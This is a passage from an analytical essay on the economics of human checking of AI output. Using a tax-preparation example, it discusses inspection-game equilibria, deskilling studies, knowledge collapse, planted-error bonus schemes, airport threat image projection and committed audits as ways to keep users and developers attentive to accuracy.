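The evidence that users are checking less is also mixed, even for coding agents. Still, if weaker checking quickly made systems worse, we would expect accuracy to have fallen in products whose users had become more trusting. The general rise in accuracy counts against such a quick decline. Developers have other reasons to improve accuracy, including benchmark rankings, business contracts and the harm from errors that no user catches. Some gains may also be a by-product of building more capable systems.

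However, rising accuracy does not show that developers are still making as much effort. In the tax example, once even the vendor's careless work had an error rate of only 0.9%, preparers stopped checking and the vendor stopped making the effort. Someone who saw only that the average error rate fell from 1% to 0.9% would have concluded that the vendor was trying slightly harder.

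## Does the loop settle at little checking, go in cycles or get worse?

In theory, the loop can settle at little checking, go in cycles or get worse. If even a developer's careless output is accurate enough, the loop settles at no checking and no extra effort. Otherwise, checking and effort may keep circling the mixed equilibrium or settle near it. Fading skill, outdated beliefs and shrinking shared knowledge could let errors rise further before users start checking again, but there is little evidence on how strong these effects are.

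### A stable outcome without checks

Suppose the tax vendor's careless work has an error rate of 0.9%, just below the preparers' 1% threshold for checking. Neither side then gains by changing its behavior alone. A preparer who checks a return anyway pays $8 to prevent $7.20 of losses, and a vendor that makes the extra effort pays $3 without any customer noticing.

The outcome is also stable. If a tenth of preparers started checking, they would lose 80 cents a return and have a reason to stop. Their checks would make effort worth only about 6 cents a return to the vendor, far less than the $3 it costs. Checking would resume only if something outside the loop changed. For example, a new tax law might raise the careless error rate to 1.5%, or the stake might rise from $1,000 to $1,250, which would lower the threshold to 0.8%.

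*Trust or Check?* reaches a similar result in a model where users and developers interact for ten rounds at a time. A developer builds either a safe system, which costs extra, or an unsafe one, which risks a penalty from a regulator. Users can refuse the system, use it without checking, or check it and stop using it if they find it unsafe. Everyone using unsafe systems without checking is a stable outcome if an unsafe system still leaves users better off than having none and the penalty is smaller than the extra cost of safety.

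If the regulator's penalty is larger than the cost of safety, the stable outcome is instead that everyone uses safe systems without checking them. The penalty applies whether or not the user checks, so it works like liability for uncaught errors in the tax example. Low checking can therefore occur with both good and bad products.

### Why checking and effort may go round in circles

When careless output is bad enough to be worth checking, the tax example has a mixed equilibrium, but its formulas don't show how people would reach it. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) describes best responses in such games as cyclical.

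Suppose there are many vendors and many preparers, who gradually copy whichever of their peers are earning more. Game theorists call the simplest version of this process *replicator dynamics*. The table follows one turn of the resulting cycle, starting when checking is at 20%. (These figures are a calculation for the tax example, with careless work at 5% errors and careful work at 0.5%.)

| Checking | Error rate | What happens next |
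|---|---|---|
| 20% (lowest) | 1% | Preparers catch few errors, so vendors keep cutting effort |
| 42% | 1.37% (highest) | More preparers take up checking, and vendors start to respond |
| 66% (highest) | 1% | Errors keep falling, and preparers start to drop their checks |
| 42% | 0.75% (lowest) | Preparers keep dropping checks, and vendors start to cut effort |

The cycle then repeats exactly. Nothing in this process pushes the two sides towards the equilibrium or away from it, so the size of the swings depends only on where they started. Over a full cycle, checking, errors and uncaught errors average their equilibrium values. The cycle doesn't make users worse off on average, but someone watching the market for only a few months could easily mistake one part of it for a trend.

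A little experimentation can stop the cycling. Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, studied players who learn from their own rewards and sometimes try the option that seems worse. When two players have two options each, any such experimentation makes their behaviour settle, though generally not at the Nash equilibrium. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (2021) found that experimentation by one of the two players can be enough.

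The difference from the Nash equilibrium can be large. Suppose both sides in the tax example choose an option that is $1 worse about 27% of the time and one that is $3 worse about 5% of the time. Preparers would then settle at checking 68% of returns, and the error rate would be 1.09%. Vendors would sometimes skip the effort as an experiment, which would keep errors slightly above the threshold and give preparers a reason to check more. An uncaught error would remain in 0.50% of returns, compared with 0.67% at the Nash equilibrium.

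*Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) shows the same stabilizing effect of experimentation in a version of matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Without experimentation, players who cared only about immediate rewards moved in closed cycles, and caring about the future could make their behaviour chaotic. When players experimented, the swings shrank until both settled at the equilibrium.

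The outcome also depends on what users can see. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) models law enforcement with an inspector who sees the current crime rate and immediately chooses the best response. The model has a stable equilibrium with some crime and some enforcement. A police force may have crime statistics, but a tax preparer has no such figure for her software's errors.

*Trust or Check?* shows that the cost of checking can affect how the loop develops. When the cost was low, the simulated developers quickly came to build safe systems. When it was an eighth of the benefit of a safe system, safety rose and fell in cycles. When it was a quarter, users stopped checking, developers took advantage, and users then abandoned the product.

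The good result with easy checks may not last, however. The penalty in these simulations was only a fifth of the cost of safety, and with a penalty that small, the paper's stability conditions rule out a lasting safe outcome if checking takes any effort at all. Users who skip the checks always do slightly better, so they should slowly replace users who check. Under the model's payoffs, unsafe development becomes profitable once about 89% of users have stopped checking. Making checks easier would delay that point but not prevent it.

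When the researchers replaced copying with learning from experience, every simulation settled down. The best results came from slow learners who experimented often. When they experimented a tenth of the time, 56% of developers stayed safe even if a check used up half the benefit of the system. Faster learners who experimented less dropped their checks sooner, and developers became unsafe even when a check used up less of the benefit. None of these papers tests its model on real users of AI.

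### When checkers get out of practice

A tax preparer who hasn't reviewed a return for two years will probably be slow when she starts again. If a check takes $20 of her time instead of $8, her threshold for checking rises from an error rate of 1% to 2.5%. She stopped checking when the error rate fell below 1%, but the rate now has to more than double before she has a reason to resume. If she also catches only 60% of errors instead of 80%, the threshold rises to 3.3%.

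When the error rate is between the old threshold and the new one, whether a preparer checks depends on whether she has stayed in practice. At an error rate of 2%, a preparer who has stayed in practice checks every return, at an average cost of $12 including the errors she misses. For one who is out of practice, checking would cost $24, so she accepts the errors at a cost of $20.

Vendors benefit from users' lost skill. With the original technology, the mixed equilibrium now has an average error rate of 2.5%, because vendors need to make the effort on only 56% of returns to keep errors down to the new threshold. Uncaught errors rise from 0.67% of returns to 1.67%. If skill stops declining, the threshold stops rising and the loop settles again at a worse level.

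Relearning also limits the damage. Suppose 100 checks would steadily cut the preparer's cost per check from $20 back to $8. At an error rate of 2%, each check prevents $16 of losses and the 100 practice checks cost an average of $14 each, so practising pays off overall, even though the early checks lose money. At 1.5%, practice would lose her $200 overall, but she would recover that within another 50 returns. A preparer who plans ahead would therefore start checking again well before errors reached 2.5%. The trap is much more serious for a skill that takes years to rebuild, or for a newcomer who never learned to do the work without AI.

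### Do people lose the skill?

Some of the best evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software can mark suspected polyps on the doctor's screen. The doctors in these studies were using the skill they would need to notice a polyp that the software had missed, though they were not checking AI output as such.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. The study compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after, 1,443 in total. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors (odds ratio 0.69).

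The study had no comparison group and didn't assign patients at random, so a different mix of patients or an unrelated trend could explain the change. Even if the preparer's catch rate in the tax example fell by the same proportion, from 80% to 63%, her threshold would rise only from 1% to 1.27%.

A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI, and counted those in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

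| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. After the doctors stopped using it, neither group's results differed significantly from those before AI. Six doctors found polyps less often than before, five found them more often, and two hardly changed.

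Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary, since the Polish study tested doctors during months when they were using AI for other patients. The Polish design is more relevant to the feedback loop, because a lawyer who uses AI every day and occasionally checks its work never gets the months without AI that might restore her skill.

The Norwegian result also does not rule out a real decline. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Some of the less experienced doctors performed very few colonoscopies after they stopped using AI, and doctors estimated polyp sizes themselves. A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, found that detection without AI held steady over three years, although doctors may have been improving for other reasons.

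### When users don't notice that quality has fallen

People who stop checking also lose their main source of information about the error rate. Suppose a tax preparer handles 25 returns a month and believes, correctly, that 0.5% of them contain an error. The vendor then stops working to keep errors down, and the rate rises to 5%. If she were checking, she would catch an error after about a month on average. If she isn't, she may not find out until the tax authority writes to her clients.

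If those letters take 18 months, she will have filed 450 error-prone returns by the time the first letter arrives, and about 22 of them will contain an error. Checking all 450 would have saved her about $14,400 after the cost of the checks.

A delay like this can also prolong a cycle. The letters keep arriving for 18 months after the vendor improves its work, so the preparer may keep checking long after she needs to. Vendors would then see heavy checking followed by none, with each change coming too late.

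If errors never come to light, the user's belief can stay wrong indefinitely. Game theorists call this a *self-confirming equilibrium*, as opposed to a Nash equilibrium. Each side responds sensibly to its beliefs and sees nothing that contradicts them.

*Trust or Check?* leaves out developers who become unsafe after earning trust. A developer in that model stays safe or unsafe for all ten rounds, so a user who has checked a few times already knows what she will get. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* includes players who build up trust and then exploit it. Players who checked only occasionally once their partner had earned their trust still did well against them. But both players had the same role, so a victim could retaliate in kind, whereas a tax preparer who uses an AI tool can only complain to the developer or stop using it.

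### When shared knowledge shrinks

A check usually relies on other people's work. The preparer may consult a guide, or an online forum where colleagues discuss difficult cases. If AI leads people to contribute less to these sources, checking gets harder for everyone.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, models how shared knowledge could decline. Each person needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of her own situation, such as one patient's symptoms. Knowledge of the situation is useless without general knowledge. When she makes an effort to learn, she finds out about her own situation and adds a little to the general knowledge that the next generation inherits. She ignores the benefit to others when deciding how much effort to make, which is another case of free-riding.

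In the main model, AI gives advice about each person's situation but adds nothing to general knowledge. People get better advice and so make less effort. General knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes, so it shrinks unless people keep adding to it. As it shrinks, studying one's own situation becomes less useful, so people make even less effort.

Whether this spiral ends in collapse depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. The *elasticity* of effort is the percentage by which effort falls when its benefit falls by 1%. Acemoglu and colleagues show that a collapse can sustain itself only if the elasticity is above 4.

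The number 4 comes from comparing the effort needed to maintain knowledge with the effort people actually make when little knowledge is left. The effort needed is proportional to the square of the amount of knowledge, while actual effort is proportional to that amount raised to half the elasticity. Suppose the elasticity is 6 and knowledge halves. The effort needed falls to a quarter, but actual effort falls to an eighth, so knowledge keeps shrinking. If the elasticity is 2, actual effort falls only by half, and knowledge can recover.

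With an elasticity above 4 and moderately accurate AI, the outcome depends on the starting point. A society that starts with plenty of shared knowledge keeps most of it, but one that starts below a tipping point loses it all. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and beyond a certain accuracy, knowledge collapses from any starting point. With an elasticity below 4, there is no tipping point, but more accurate AI still reduces how much knowledge people maintain.

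Welfare in the model therefore tends to rise with accuracy up to some point and then fall. When people are very good at pooling what they learn and the elasticity is above 4, the best precision (one divided by the variance of the AI's errors) is at least 80% of the level that makes collapse inevitable. Because the two levels can be this close, a regulator aiming for the best one would need to know the collapse level quite accurately. Better pooling of human knowledge, by contrast, always raises welfare in the model and makes collapse less likely.

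An elasticity above 4 is a strong response, compared with only 1 in the earlier model of partial checking. Real AI systems also explain general principles as well as individual cases. Acemoglu and colleagues find that their main results hold if AI also helps people pool knowledge. If AI can create some general knowledge itself, some general knowledge remains after a collapse.

The paper also cites evidence that activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, fell as people turned to AI. This supports the first step of the mechanism, but it doesn't show that programmers know less or find it harder to check code. The paper's model doesn't include anyone checking AI advice or a developer deciding how much to invest, so applying it to the feedback loop is an extension.

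### When everyone else has stopped checking

Hila adds pressure from competitors to these forces. He treats the choice between careful and careless use of AI as a prisoner's dilemma. Each person does better by being careless, whatever the others do, but everyone would be better off if all were careful than if all were careless.

Suppose, with invented figures, that two tax firms each earn $10 a return if both check their AI's work. If only one stops checking, it undercuts the other and earns $12, while the careful firm earns $5. If both stop, clients come to distrust them and each earns $7. Each firm earns more by not checking, whatever the other does, so both stop and earn $3 less a return than if both had checked.

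Hila calls the result *delegation lock-in*. People who would prefer to check stop doing so because the majority produces more work in less time. In Hila's formula, the appeal of delegating work to AI depends on the quality of the results divided by the effort they take, and on a benefit that grows with the number of people who delegate. Beyond some level of adoption, quality falls because undetected errors spread and people lose the ability to recognise them, but the benefit of doing what others do can keep people delegating.

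He doesn't expect lock-in to last in every case. It may break down once errors have multiplied and nobody can tell good work from bad. He also describes two better outcomes. In *stratified assurance*, a lasting minority who care about accuracy or understanding keep checking. In *high-integrity provenance*, organisations set rules for how people must use AI and document its work.

The paper has no data and assumes the order of payoffs that creates the dilemma. If clients could tell which firm checked its work, the careful firm might charge more, and the dilemma could disappear. A firm that is liable for its clients' losses also has less to gain from undercutting. The argument is most convincing for work that many people pass along without knowing who checked it, such as market research or background memos.

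### Harmless and harmful low checking

Whether a low rate of checking does harm depends on how rare errors are and who bears the consequences. Someone who asks an AI when to plant tomatoes can skip checking the answer even if it is wrong one time in 20, because the loss is small and falls only on her.

The table compares four situations in which the tax preparer checks nothing. As before, an uncaught error costs her $1,000 and her client $2,000, and a check catches 80% of errors.

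| Situation | Cost of a check | Average saving for her | Average saving for the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate of 0.2% | $8 | $1.60 | $3.20 |
| Error rate of 0.9% | $8 | $7.20 | $14.40 |
| Error rate of 2%, and she is out of practice | $20 | $16.00 | $32.00 |
| Error rate of 5%, but she believes it is 0.5% | $8 | $40.00 | $80.00 |

At 0.2%, a check costs the preparer and client together more than it saves them. At 0.9%, skipping it is sensible for the preparer but bad for the client. The preparer who is out of practice is also acting sensibly if she considers only the next return, though both she and the client would gain if she regained her skill. In the last case, the preparer's mistaken belief hurts both her and the client.

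Users do no checking in any of the four situations, so the checking rate alone can't distinguish them. To tell them apart, someone has to measure the true error rate independently and find out who bears the losses. Even at an error rate of 0.2%, the vendor may have no reason to make improvements that would be worth their cost.

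## How can checking be kept up when errors are rare?

An employer can keep people checking a very accurate AI by planting errors in its output and paying a bonus for each one they find. Paying for accurate results instead becomes far too expensive as errors get rarer. The best-tested alternative is to have people check only the cases where the AI is unsure, but this may leave them with little to do as AI improves.

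### Why paying for accurate results fails

Suppose a tax firm employs a reviewer to check returns that an AI has prepared. The firm can't see how carefully she reads, so it pays her a bonus *R* for each return that is correct. As in the earlier model of partial checking, catching a share *x* of the errors takes effort worth *Kx*²/2, with *K* at $40. Her effort affects the bonus only when the AI has made an error, which happens with probability *p*, so she chooses *x* = *pR*/*K*. To get her to catch half the errors, the firm must set *R* at $20/*p*.

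| | Error rate of 5% | Error rate of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for each correct return | $400 | $4,000 |
| Her average pay if she checks nothing | $380 | $3,980 |
| Her average pay if she catches half the errors | $390 | $3,990 |
| Cost of her effort | $5 | $5 |

Nearly all of this money rewards her for the AI's accuracy. Catching half the errors adds only $10 to her pay at either error rate, but at 0.5% the firm must pay her $3,980 a return before it gets any checking.

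Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School named this problem the *human-AI contracting paradox* in 2025. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, even when careful human checking would give the best results, a firm may delay using advanced AI, rely on the AI alone and accept some failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li extend the result to other payment rules. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct outputs, the pay needed to sustain a given effort grows at least as fast as 1/*p* as the error rate *p* falls. Under any other rule based only on which outputs are correct, the pay needed also grows without limit, at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/*p* for a worker who doesn't mind risk. When the error rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, the first lower bound rises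 tenfold and the second by about 77%. Ordinary spot checks don't solve the problem, because most of the outputs in the sample would have been right whatever the reviewer did.

These results assume, among other things, that the firm can't fine the reviewer. If it could, then at an error rate of 0.5% it could pay her $15 a return and deduct $4,000 for each error she missed. This would give her the same reason to check at an average cost of $5 a return, but few reviewers could afford such a fine. The proof of the general result also assumes that a single payment rule has to work at every error rate. A firm that knew the rate was 0.5% could instead promise about $6,600 for each batch of 200 returns with no errors left after review. In the same model, that would cost about $20 a return, but the firm would have to verify the whole batch.

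Employers may also stop asking for careful work. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, model a worker who always succeeds when careful but only sometimes when careless. They assume that AI makes careless work easier to a greater degree than careful work.

In an invented example, a success is worth $50 to a firm. Careful work always succeeds and costs the worker $5 of effort, while careless work succeeds 80% of the time and costs him $3. The firm has to pay him $10 per success to make care worth his while, which leaves it $40. AI then cuts the effort costs to $4.50 for careful work and $1 for careless work. The firm would now have to pay $17.50 per success to get careful work, leaving it $32.50, so it does better to pay him $1 for careless work and keep $39 on average. The firm is $1 worse off than it was without AI, and the worker is $5 worse off because his pay now only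 covers his effort.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) finds a similar effect in a model of investment. Better AI makes projects more likely to succeed even when the worker shirks, so firms have to pay more to motivate effort. Neither result comes from observing how real firms respond to AI.

### Paying people to find planted errors

The tax firm could avoid paying the reviewer for the AI's accuracy by rewarding her only when she catches an error. In the example, this would cost an average of $10 a return at either error rate. But at a 0.5% error rate, the reward would have to be $4,000, and she would earn it only once in about 400 returns. If the AI improved again without the firm noticing, the reward would become too small.

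By planting errors, an employer can control how often there is an error to find. In Yin, Su and Li's scheme, the employer makes the AI's output wrong on a random share *r* of tasks to which it already knows the answers. These are called *sentinel tasks*. The worker gets a bonus *b* for each one she corrects. She knows *r* and *b* but not which tasks are sentinels, so she has to decide how carefully to check each task before she knows whether it carries a bonus.

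The value to her of a little more effort then rises with *r* and *b* and doesn't depend on the AI's own error rate. In the simplest case, where she doesn't mind risk and the cost of effort is half its square, her effort equals *r* × *b*. In the tax example, it equals (*r* × *b*)/*K*, with *K* = 40. If the firm plants errors in 2% of returns and pays $1,000 for each one she corrects, she catches (0.02 × 1,000)/40, or half, of the planted errors. The bonuses average $10 a return whether the AI is wrong 5% of the time or 0.005%.

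The researchers tested the scheme on data from a political survey and a protein study, using labels that people had checked to estimate a figure. For the same precision, it cost about 80% less than three other methods on the survey data and about 70% less on the protein data. However, the workers were simulated and responded to pay exactly according to the formula. Real people might not work out what *r* × *b* is worth, or might resent the trick.

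Planted errors can also do harm if they slip through. If 0.5% of returns contain a real error and the reviewer catches half of all errors, 0.25% of returns leave her desk with a real error and 1% with a planted one. The firm has to remove the planted errors before it files the returns. If it overlooked a quarter of those she missed, it would double the number of errors that reach the tax authority.

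### Can checkers tell which errors are planted?

A reviewer who could recognise planted errors at a glance would collect the bonuses and ignore the other returns. Her effort on an ordinary return depends on how likely she thinks it is to contain a planted error. If she can rule out planted errors well enough to lower that estimate from 2% to 1%, she will catch only a quarter of the real errors.

Yin, Su and Li suggest two ways to make sentinels. The employer can alter correct AI answers, which is easy to do in bulk but may produce errors unlike the AI's own. It can also reuse old AI mistakes that someone has already corrected. These are harder to recognise as sentinels because they are real, but the employer needs a stock of them. As the AI improves, that stock grows more slowly, and the old mistakes may no longer resemble the AI's current ones.

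The disguise matters less when errors are hard to find but easy to fix. A proofreader looking for a planted factual error has to read the whole text and would notice most real ones on the way. Another simulation used an imperfect disguise, so workers thought an ordinary task was only 80% as likely to be a sentinel as they would have with a perfect one. The scheme did somewhat worse but still beat the other methods.

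### Planted weapons at airports

Airports have used a form of planted error for more than two decades. In *threat image projection*, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. When the US Federal Aviation Administration introduced the system, officials hoped it would make screeners more diligent, according to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000). The system also recorded screeners' responses.

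The airport version avoids the problem of planted errors slipping through because the weapon exists only on the screen. When a screener spots it, the system immediately identifies it as fictional, and she examines the bag again without it.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these events from 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system added a fictional threat to 2.9% of bags. Screeners who found more fictional threats also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Planted errors can therefore measure how well someone finds real ones, though an earlier study found this link in only one of its two data sets.

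Judging one person's performance takes many planted errors. After about 100 planted threats, some 70% of the variation in baggage screeners' scores reflected real differences between them, and the rest was chance. Buser and colleagues cite advice that this share should be at least 80%, and ideally 90%, before scores have consequences for individuals. By the formula they tested, reaching 80% would take about 170 planted threats, and reaching 90% would take about 390. If 2.9% of bags contain a planted threat, a screener has to check about 3,400 bags to encounter 100. A tax preparer who handles 25 returns a month, with errors planted in 2% of them, would need almost 17 years to encounter 100.

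Some planted threats look fake. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 screeners search for threats in X-ray images built from 600 real projections. About one projection in six had a visible flaw, such as a bomb at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Screeners found misaligned threats more easily, but the effect was small. The researchers estimate that without such flaws, screeners at the airport would have missed 12.8% of planted threats instead of 11.7%.

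Both studies support using planted threats to measure performance. Neither compared screeners with and without the system, so they don't show how much it helps people find real weapons. The prevalence effect gives some reason to expect a benefit, because planted threats make targets less rare. Airports use the results differently from Yin, Su and Li's scheme. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who score too low, but only some airports reward or penalise screeners based on their scores.

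A law firm or a hospital could run a similar system for its own staff, but someone who uses an AI tool on their own has no employer to plant the errors or pay the bonus.

### Making each check cheaper

Reducing *k*, the effort a check takes, makes checking worthwhile at lower error rates, and in the inspection game it also leads the developer to make fewer errors. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon recommends anything that makes inspection faster or easier, including AI tools that help people audit other AI output, though this is expert advice rather than a trial result.

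A link to the exact passage that supports a claim saves the user from searching for it. *To Believe or Not To Believe* found that showing people such passages sped up checking, with some loss of accuracy on longer answers.

Software tests and formal proofs can reduce the work of checking much further. A programmer can run a thousand tests in seconds, and a proof-checking program can confirm every step of a mathematical argument written in its language. Someone still has to make sure that the tests cover what matters, or that the theorem is the intended one. No comparable method exists for most legal advice or medical opinions.

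AI reviewers are cheap and can read almost anything. Suppose one costs the tax preparer 50 cents a return and catches 60% of errors. It would be worth using if more than about 0.08% of returns had errors, compared with 1% for checking by hand. At an error rate of 0.5%, it would save her $3 a return before its cost and leave errors in 0.2% of returns, too few for her own $8 check to be worthwhile. But if it shared most of the first AI's blind spots and caught only 5% of errors, it would save her 25 cents a return, less than it costs. Its catch rate could also vary by type of error, as it did for the AI agent in Liu and colleagues' study.

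Automatic checks that take little effort to run protect users more reliably than they put pressure on developers. If an AI reviewer corrects an error without flagging it, the preparer may never know about it, and the vendor won't get a complaint.

### Sending people only the doubtful cases

Checking also catches more errors for the same effort if the AI can flag its doubtful outputs. Suppose the tax software has an average error rate of 0.5%, but can flag a tenth of returns in which the rate is 4%. Checking every return would cost the preparer $8 a return and save $4. Checking only the flagged ones would cost 80 cents and save $3.20, averaged over all returns, and would cut the rate of uncaught errors from 0.5% to 0.18%.

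Agarwal and colleagues tested this idea in the second round of their fact-checking experiment. The first round had measured how often people were right at each level of AI confidence. Based on those results, the best policy was to let the AI decide when it gave a statement a below 33% or above 69% probability of being true, and to give people the rest along with the AI's assessment. New participants then judged statements under this policy and four others. The time in the table is an average over all statements, including those the AI decided.

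| Who decides | Right answers | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone (calculated) | 73.3% | none |
| People, without AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People, seeing the AI's assessment | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People, seeing one of three levels of AI confidence | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI when confident; otherwise people, seeing its assessment | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI when confident; otherwise people, without AI | 74.7% | 16 seconds |

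Splitting the work between people and the AI gave better results than having people judge everything, and took less than half the time. Showing people the AI's assessment of the doubtful cases made little difference. When people had to make every decision, showing them three levels of confidence, like a traffic light, worked as well as showing exact probabilities.

Under the policy, nobody checks the cases the AI decides confidently, so its mistakes in those cases go uncaught. If the AI decides a case at 95% confidence, it will be wrong about one time in 20. This is acceptable for trivia but may not be for a cancer diagnosis, where a missed case can do far more harm than a false alarm. The confidence figures also have to be accurate. Agarwal and colleagues adjusted theirs using thousands of statements with known answers, and a firm would have to do the same whenever the developer changed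 the model.

Bastani and Cachon's work suggests a similar remedy when an AI can't rate its own confidence. The Wharton summary advises firms to prefer an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know which tasks to check.

### Keeping checkers good at it

One way to protect *m*, the catch rate, is a *forcing prompt*, which makes users give their own answer, or at least wait, before they see the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos compared forcing prompts with simple explanations of the AI's advice in an experiment with 199 people. Forcing prompts were better at stopping people from following the AI when it was wrong, but people gave the most effective designs the worst ratings.

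Forcing prompts also make checking slower. If one raised the tax preparer's catch rate from 80% to 90% but raised the cost of each check from $8 to $12, her threshold would rise from 1% to 1.33%, so she would stop checking sooner as the AI improved. The prompts could also backfire with people who, like Agarwal and colleagues' participants, already have too much faith in their own findings. Asking them to commit to an answer first might make them even less willing to accept a correction from the AI.

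Periods without AI are meant to keep skills from fading. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models how much work people have to do themselves to stay in practice. In its basic version, they learn only from cases in which they are fully engaged and the AI fails, and they lose skill on cases they leave to the AI. If *φ* is the skill they gain from such a failure and *γ* the skill they lose on each case they leave to the AI, the share of cases they have to handle themselves is at least

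*γ* / (*φp* + *γ*).

Suppose people learn as much from one failure as they lose over ten unattended cases. They then have to handle 67% of cases themselves when the AI's error rate is 5%, and 95% when it is 0.5%. In the paper's radiology example, the share is more than 90%, so a hospital that followed this rule would get little benefit from its AI.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that people learn nothing from cases the AI gets right. In another version in the paper, where they learn something from those cases, the required share still rises as the AI improves unless a correct output teaches as much as a failure. But the rise can be much smaller, such as from 41% to only 49% if a correct output teaches a tenth as much as a failure. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial, which found no lasting loss of skill, also suggests that such a drastic rule may be unnecessary.

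Planted errors could also serve as practice. If users learn as much from a planted error as from a real one, planting errors in another 2% of cases would cut the required share in the basic version from 95% to 80%.

### Is it worth keeping people checking?

When errors are rare and cost little, it may be sensible to stop checking. The planted-error scheme can sustain effort at any error rate, but it doesn't make the effort worthwhile. A reviewer who catches half the errors puts in $5 of effort per return. At an error rate of 0.5%, if an uncaught error costs the firm $1,000, her work prevents an average of only $2.50 in losses per return. If the error also costs the client $2,000, her work prevents $7.50, which justifies the effort but is less than the $10 the firm pays in bonuses. At an error rate of 0.05%, the effort wouldn't be justified even with the client's losses included.

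Agarwal and colleagues' forecast for newer AI supports this objection. With GPT-4o, the best policy sent 45.5% of statements to people and was 2.3 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone. With GPT-5.6 Sol, they predict the best policy would send people 13.9% of statements and gain only 0.4 points. People would still do better than the AI on those statements, but usually by very little. The AI may also make fewer errors than measured, since 12 of the 20 apparent mistakes the researchers examined came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the data.

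This prediction is about an average over trivia questions, where every mistake has the same weight. A hospital or a bank may care more about a few very harmful mistakes. The threshold formula applies to both cases, as long as *L* includes everyone's losses.

Checking also shows whether the error rate has changed, and a large firm can detect a change with a small random sample. A tax firm with 100,000 returns a year could check one in 20 for $40,000. At an error rate of 0.5%, its reviewers would find about two errors every five weeks. If the rate rose to 5%, they would find almost four a week and know within a month that something was wrong. Even at the 5% rate, a preparer with 25 returns a month who checked the same share would wait an average of 20 months to find her first error.

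## How can developers be kept investing in accuracy when users rarely check?

An auditor who promises to check a fixed share of outputs, and can't back out, can keep a developer working on accuracy even when users have stopped checking. Published error rates can also help if customers understand them. Existing law does less, because it makes developers pay for some physical injuries but leaves most financial losses with users and their clients.

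### Audits that can't be cancelled

In the tax example, preparers check about 42% of returns, the vendor makes the effort on 89% of all returns, and the error rate is 1%. Suppose the preparers instead pay an auditor to check a random 42% of returns, and the auditor must keep checking at that rate whatever it finds. Skipping the effort would then save the vendor $3 a return but cost it slightly more than $3 in penalties, so it makes the effort every time.

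| | Preparers check as they like | Committed audit |
|---|---|---|
| Returns checked | 42% | 42% |
| Error rate | 1% | 0.5% |
| Uncaught errors | 0.67% | 0.33% |
| Preparer's cost per return | $10.00 | $6.67 |
| Vendor's cost per return | $3.33 | $3.33 |
| Client's loss per return | $13.33 | $6.67 |

Both columns have the same amount of checking. Errors fall only because the vendor knows the checks will continue after its work improves.

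That promise is hard to keep. At an error rate of 0.5%, a check costs $8 and saves the preparer $4 on average, so she would rather cancel the audit. If the vendor expects her to cancel, it goes back to putting less effort into accuracy. A long contract or a legal duty could prevent this. An auditor that also counted the client's losses would need less outside pressure to keep auditing, because a check at that error rate saves the preparer and client a combined $12, more than the $8 it costs.

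Game theorists call this kind of commitment *inspector leadership*. According to von Stengel's *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), Michael Maschler introduced it in 1966. It became a standard part of the theory. *Inspection games*, by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), describes an inspector who leads by announcing a strategy and committing to it. *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter of *Compliance Quantified*, stresses that the announcement has to be credible.

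In von Stengel's model, an inspector has a limited number of visits over a longer period, and the other side can count them. If the inspector commits to a random schedule, the other side obeys the rules as long as any visits remain. Suppose there is one visit in two months, and the penalty for getting caught equals the gain from a successful violation. The inspector should visit in the first month with probability one third and otherwise in the second. The other side then obeys the rules in the first month, but if the visit happened that month, it can cheat safely in the second.

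An AI auditor should therefore not let the developer know when the checks are over. Choosing each return independently, as in the tax example, works because a check on one return doesn't make a check on the next any less likely.

### Fewer audits with larger penalties

When preparers chose how much to check, a larger penalty led them to check less and left the error rate unchanged. An auditor who commits to an audit rate in advance can save money by raising the penalty and auditing fewer returns, without weakening the penalty's effect. For this to work in the tax example, the share of returns audited times the penalty must be at least about $83.

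| Penalty per error found | Returns audited | Uncaught errors | Preparer's cost | Client's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 42% | 0.33% | $6.67 | $6.67 |
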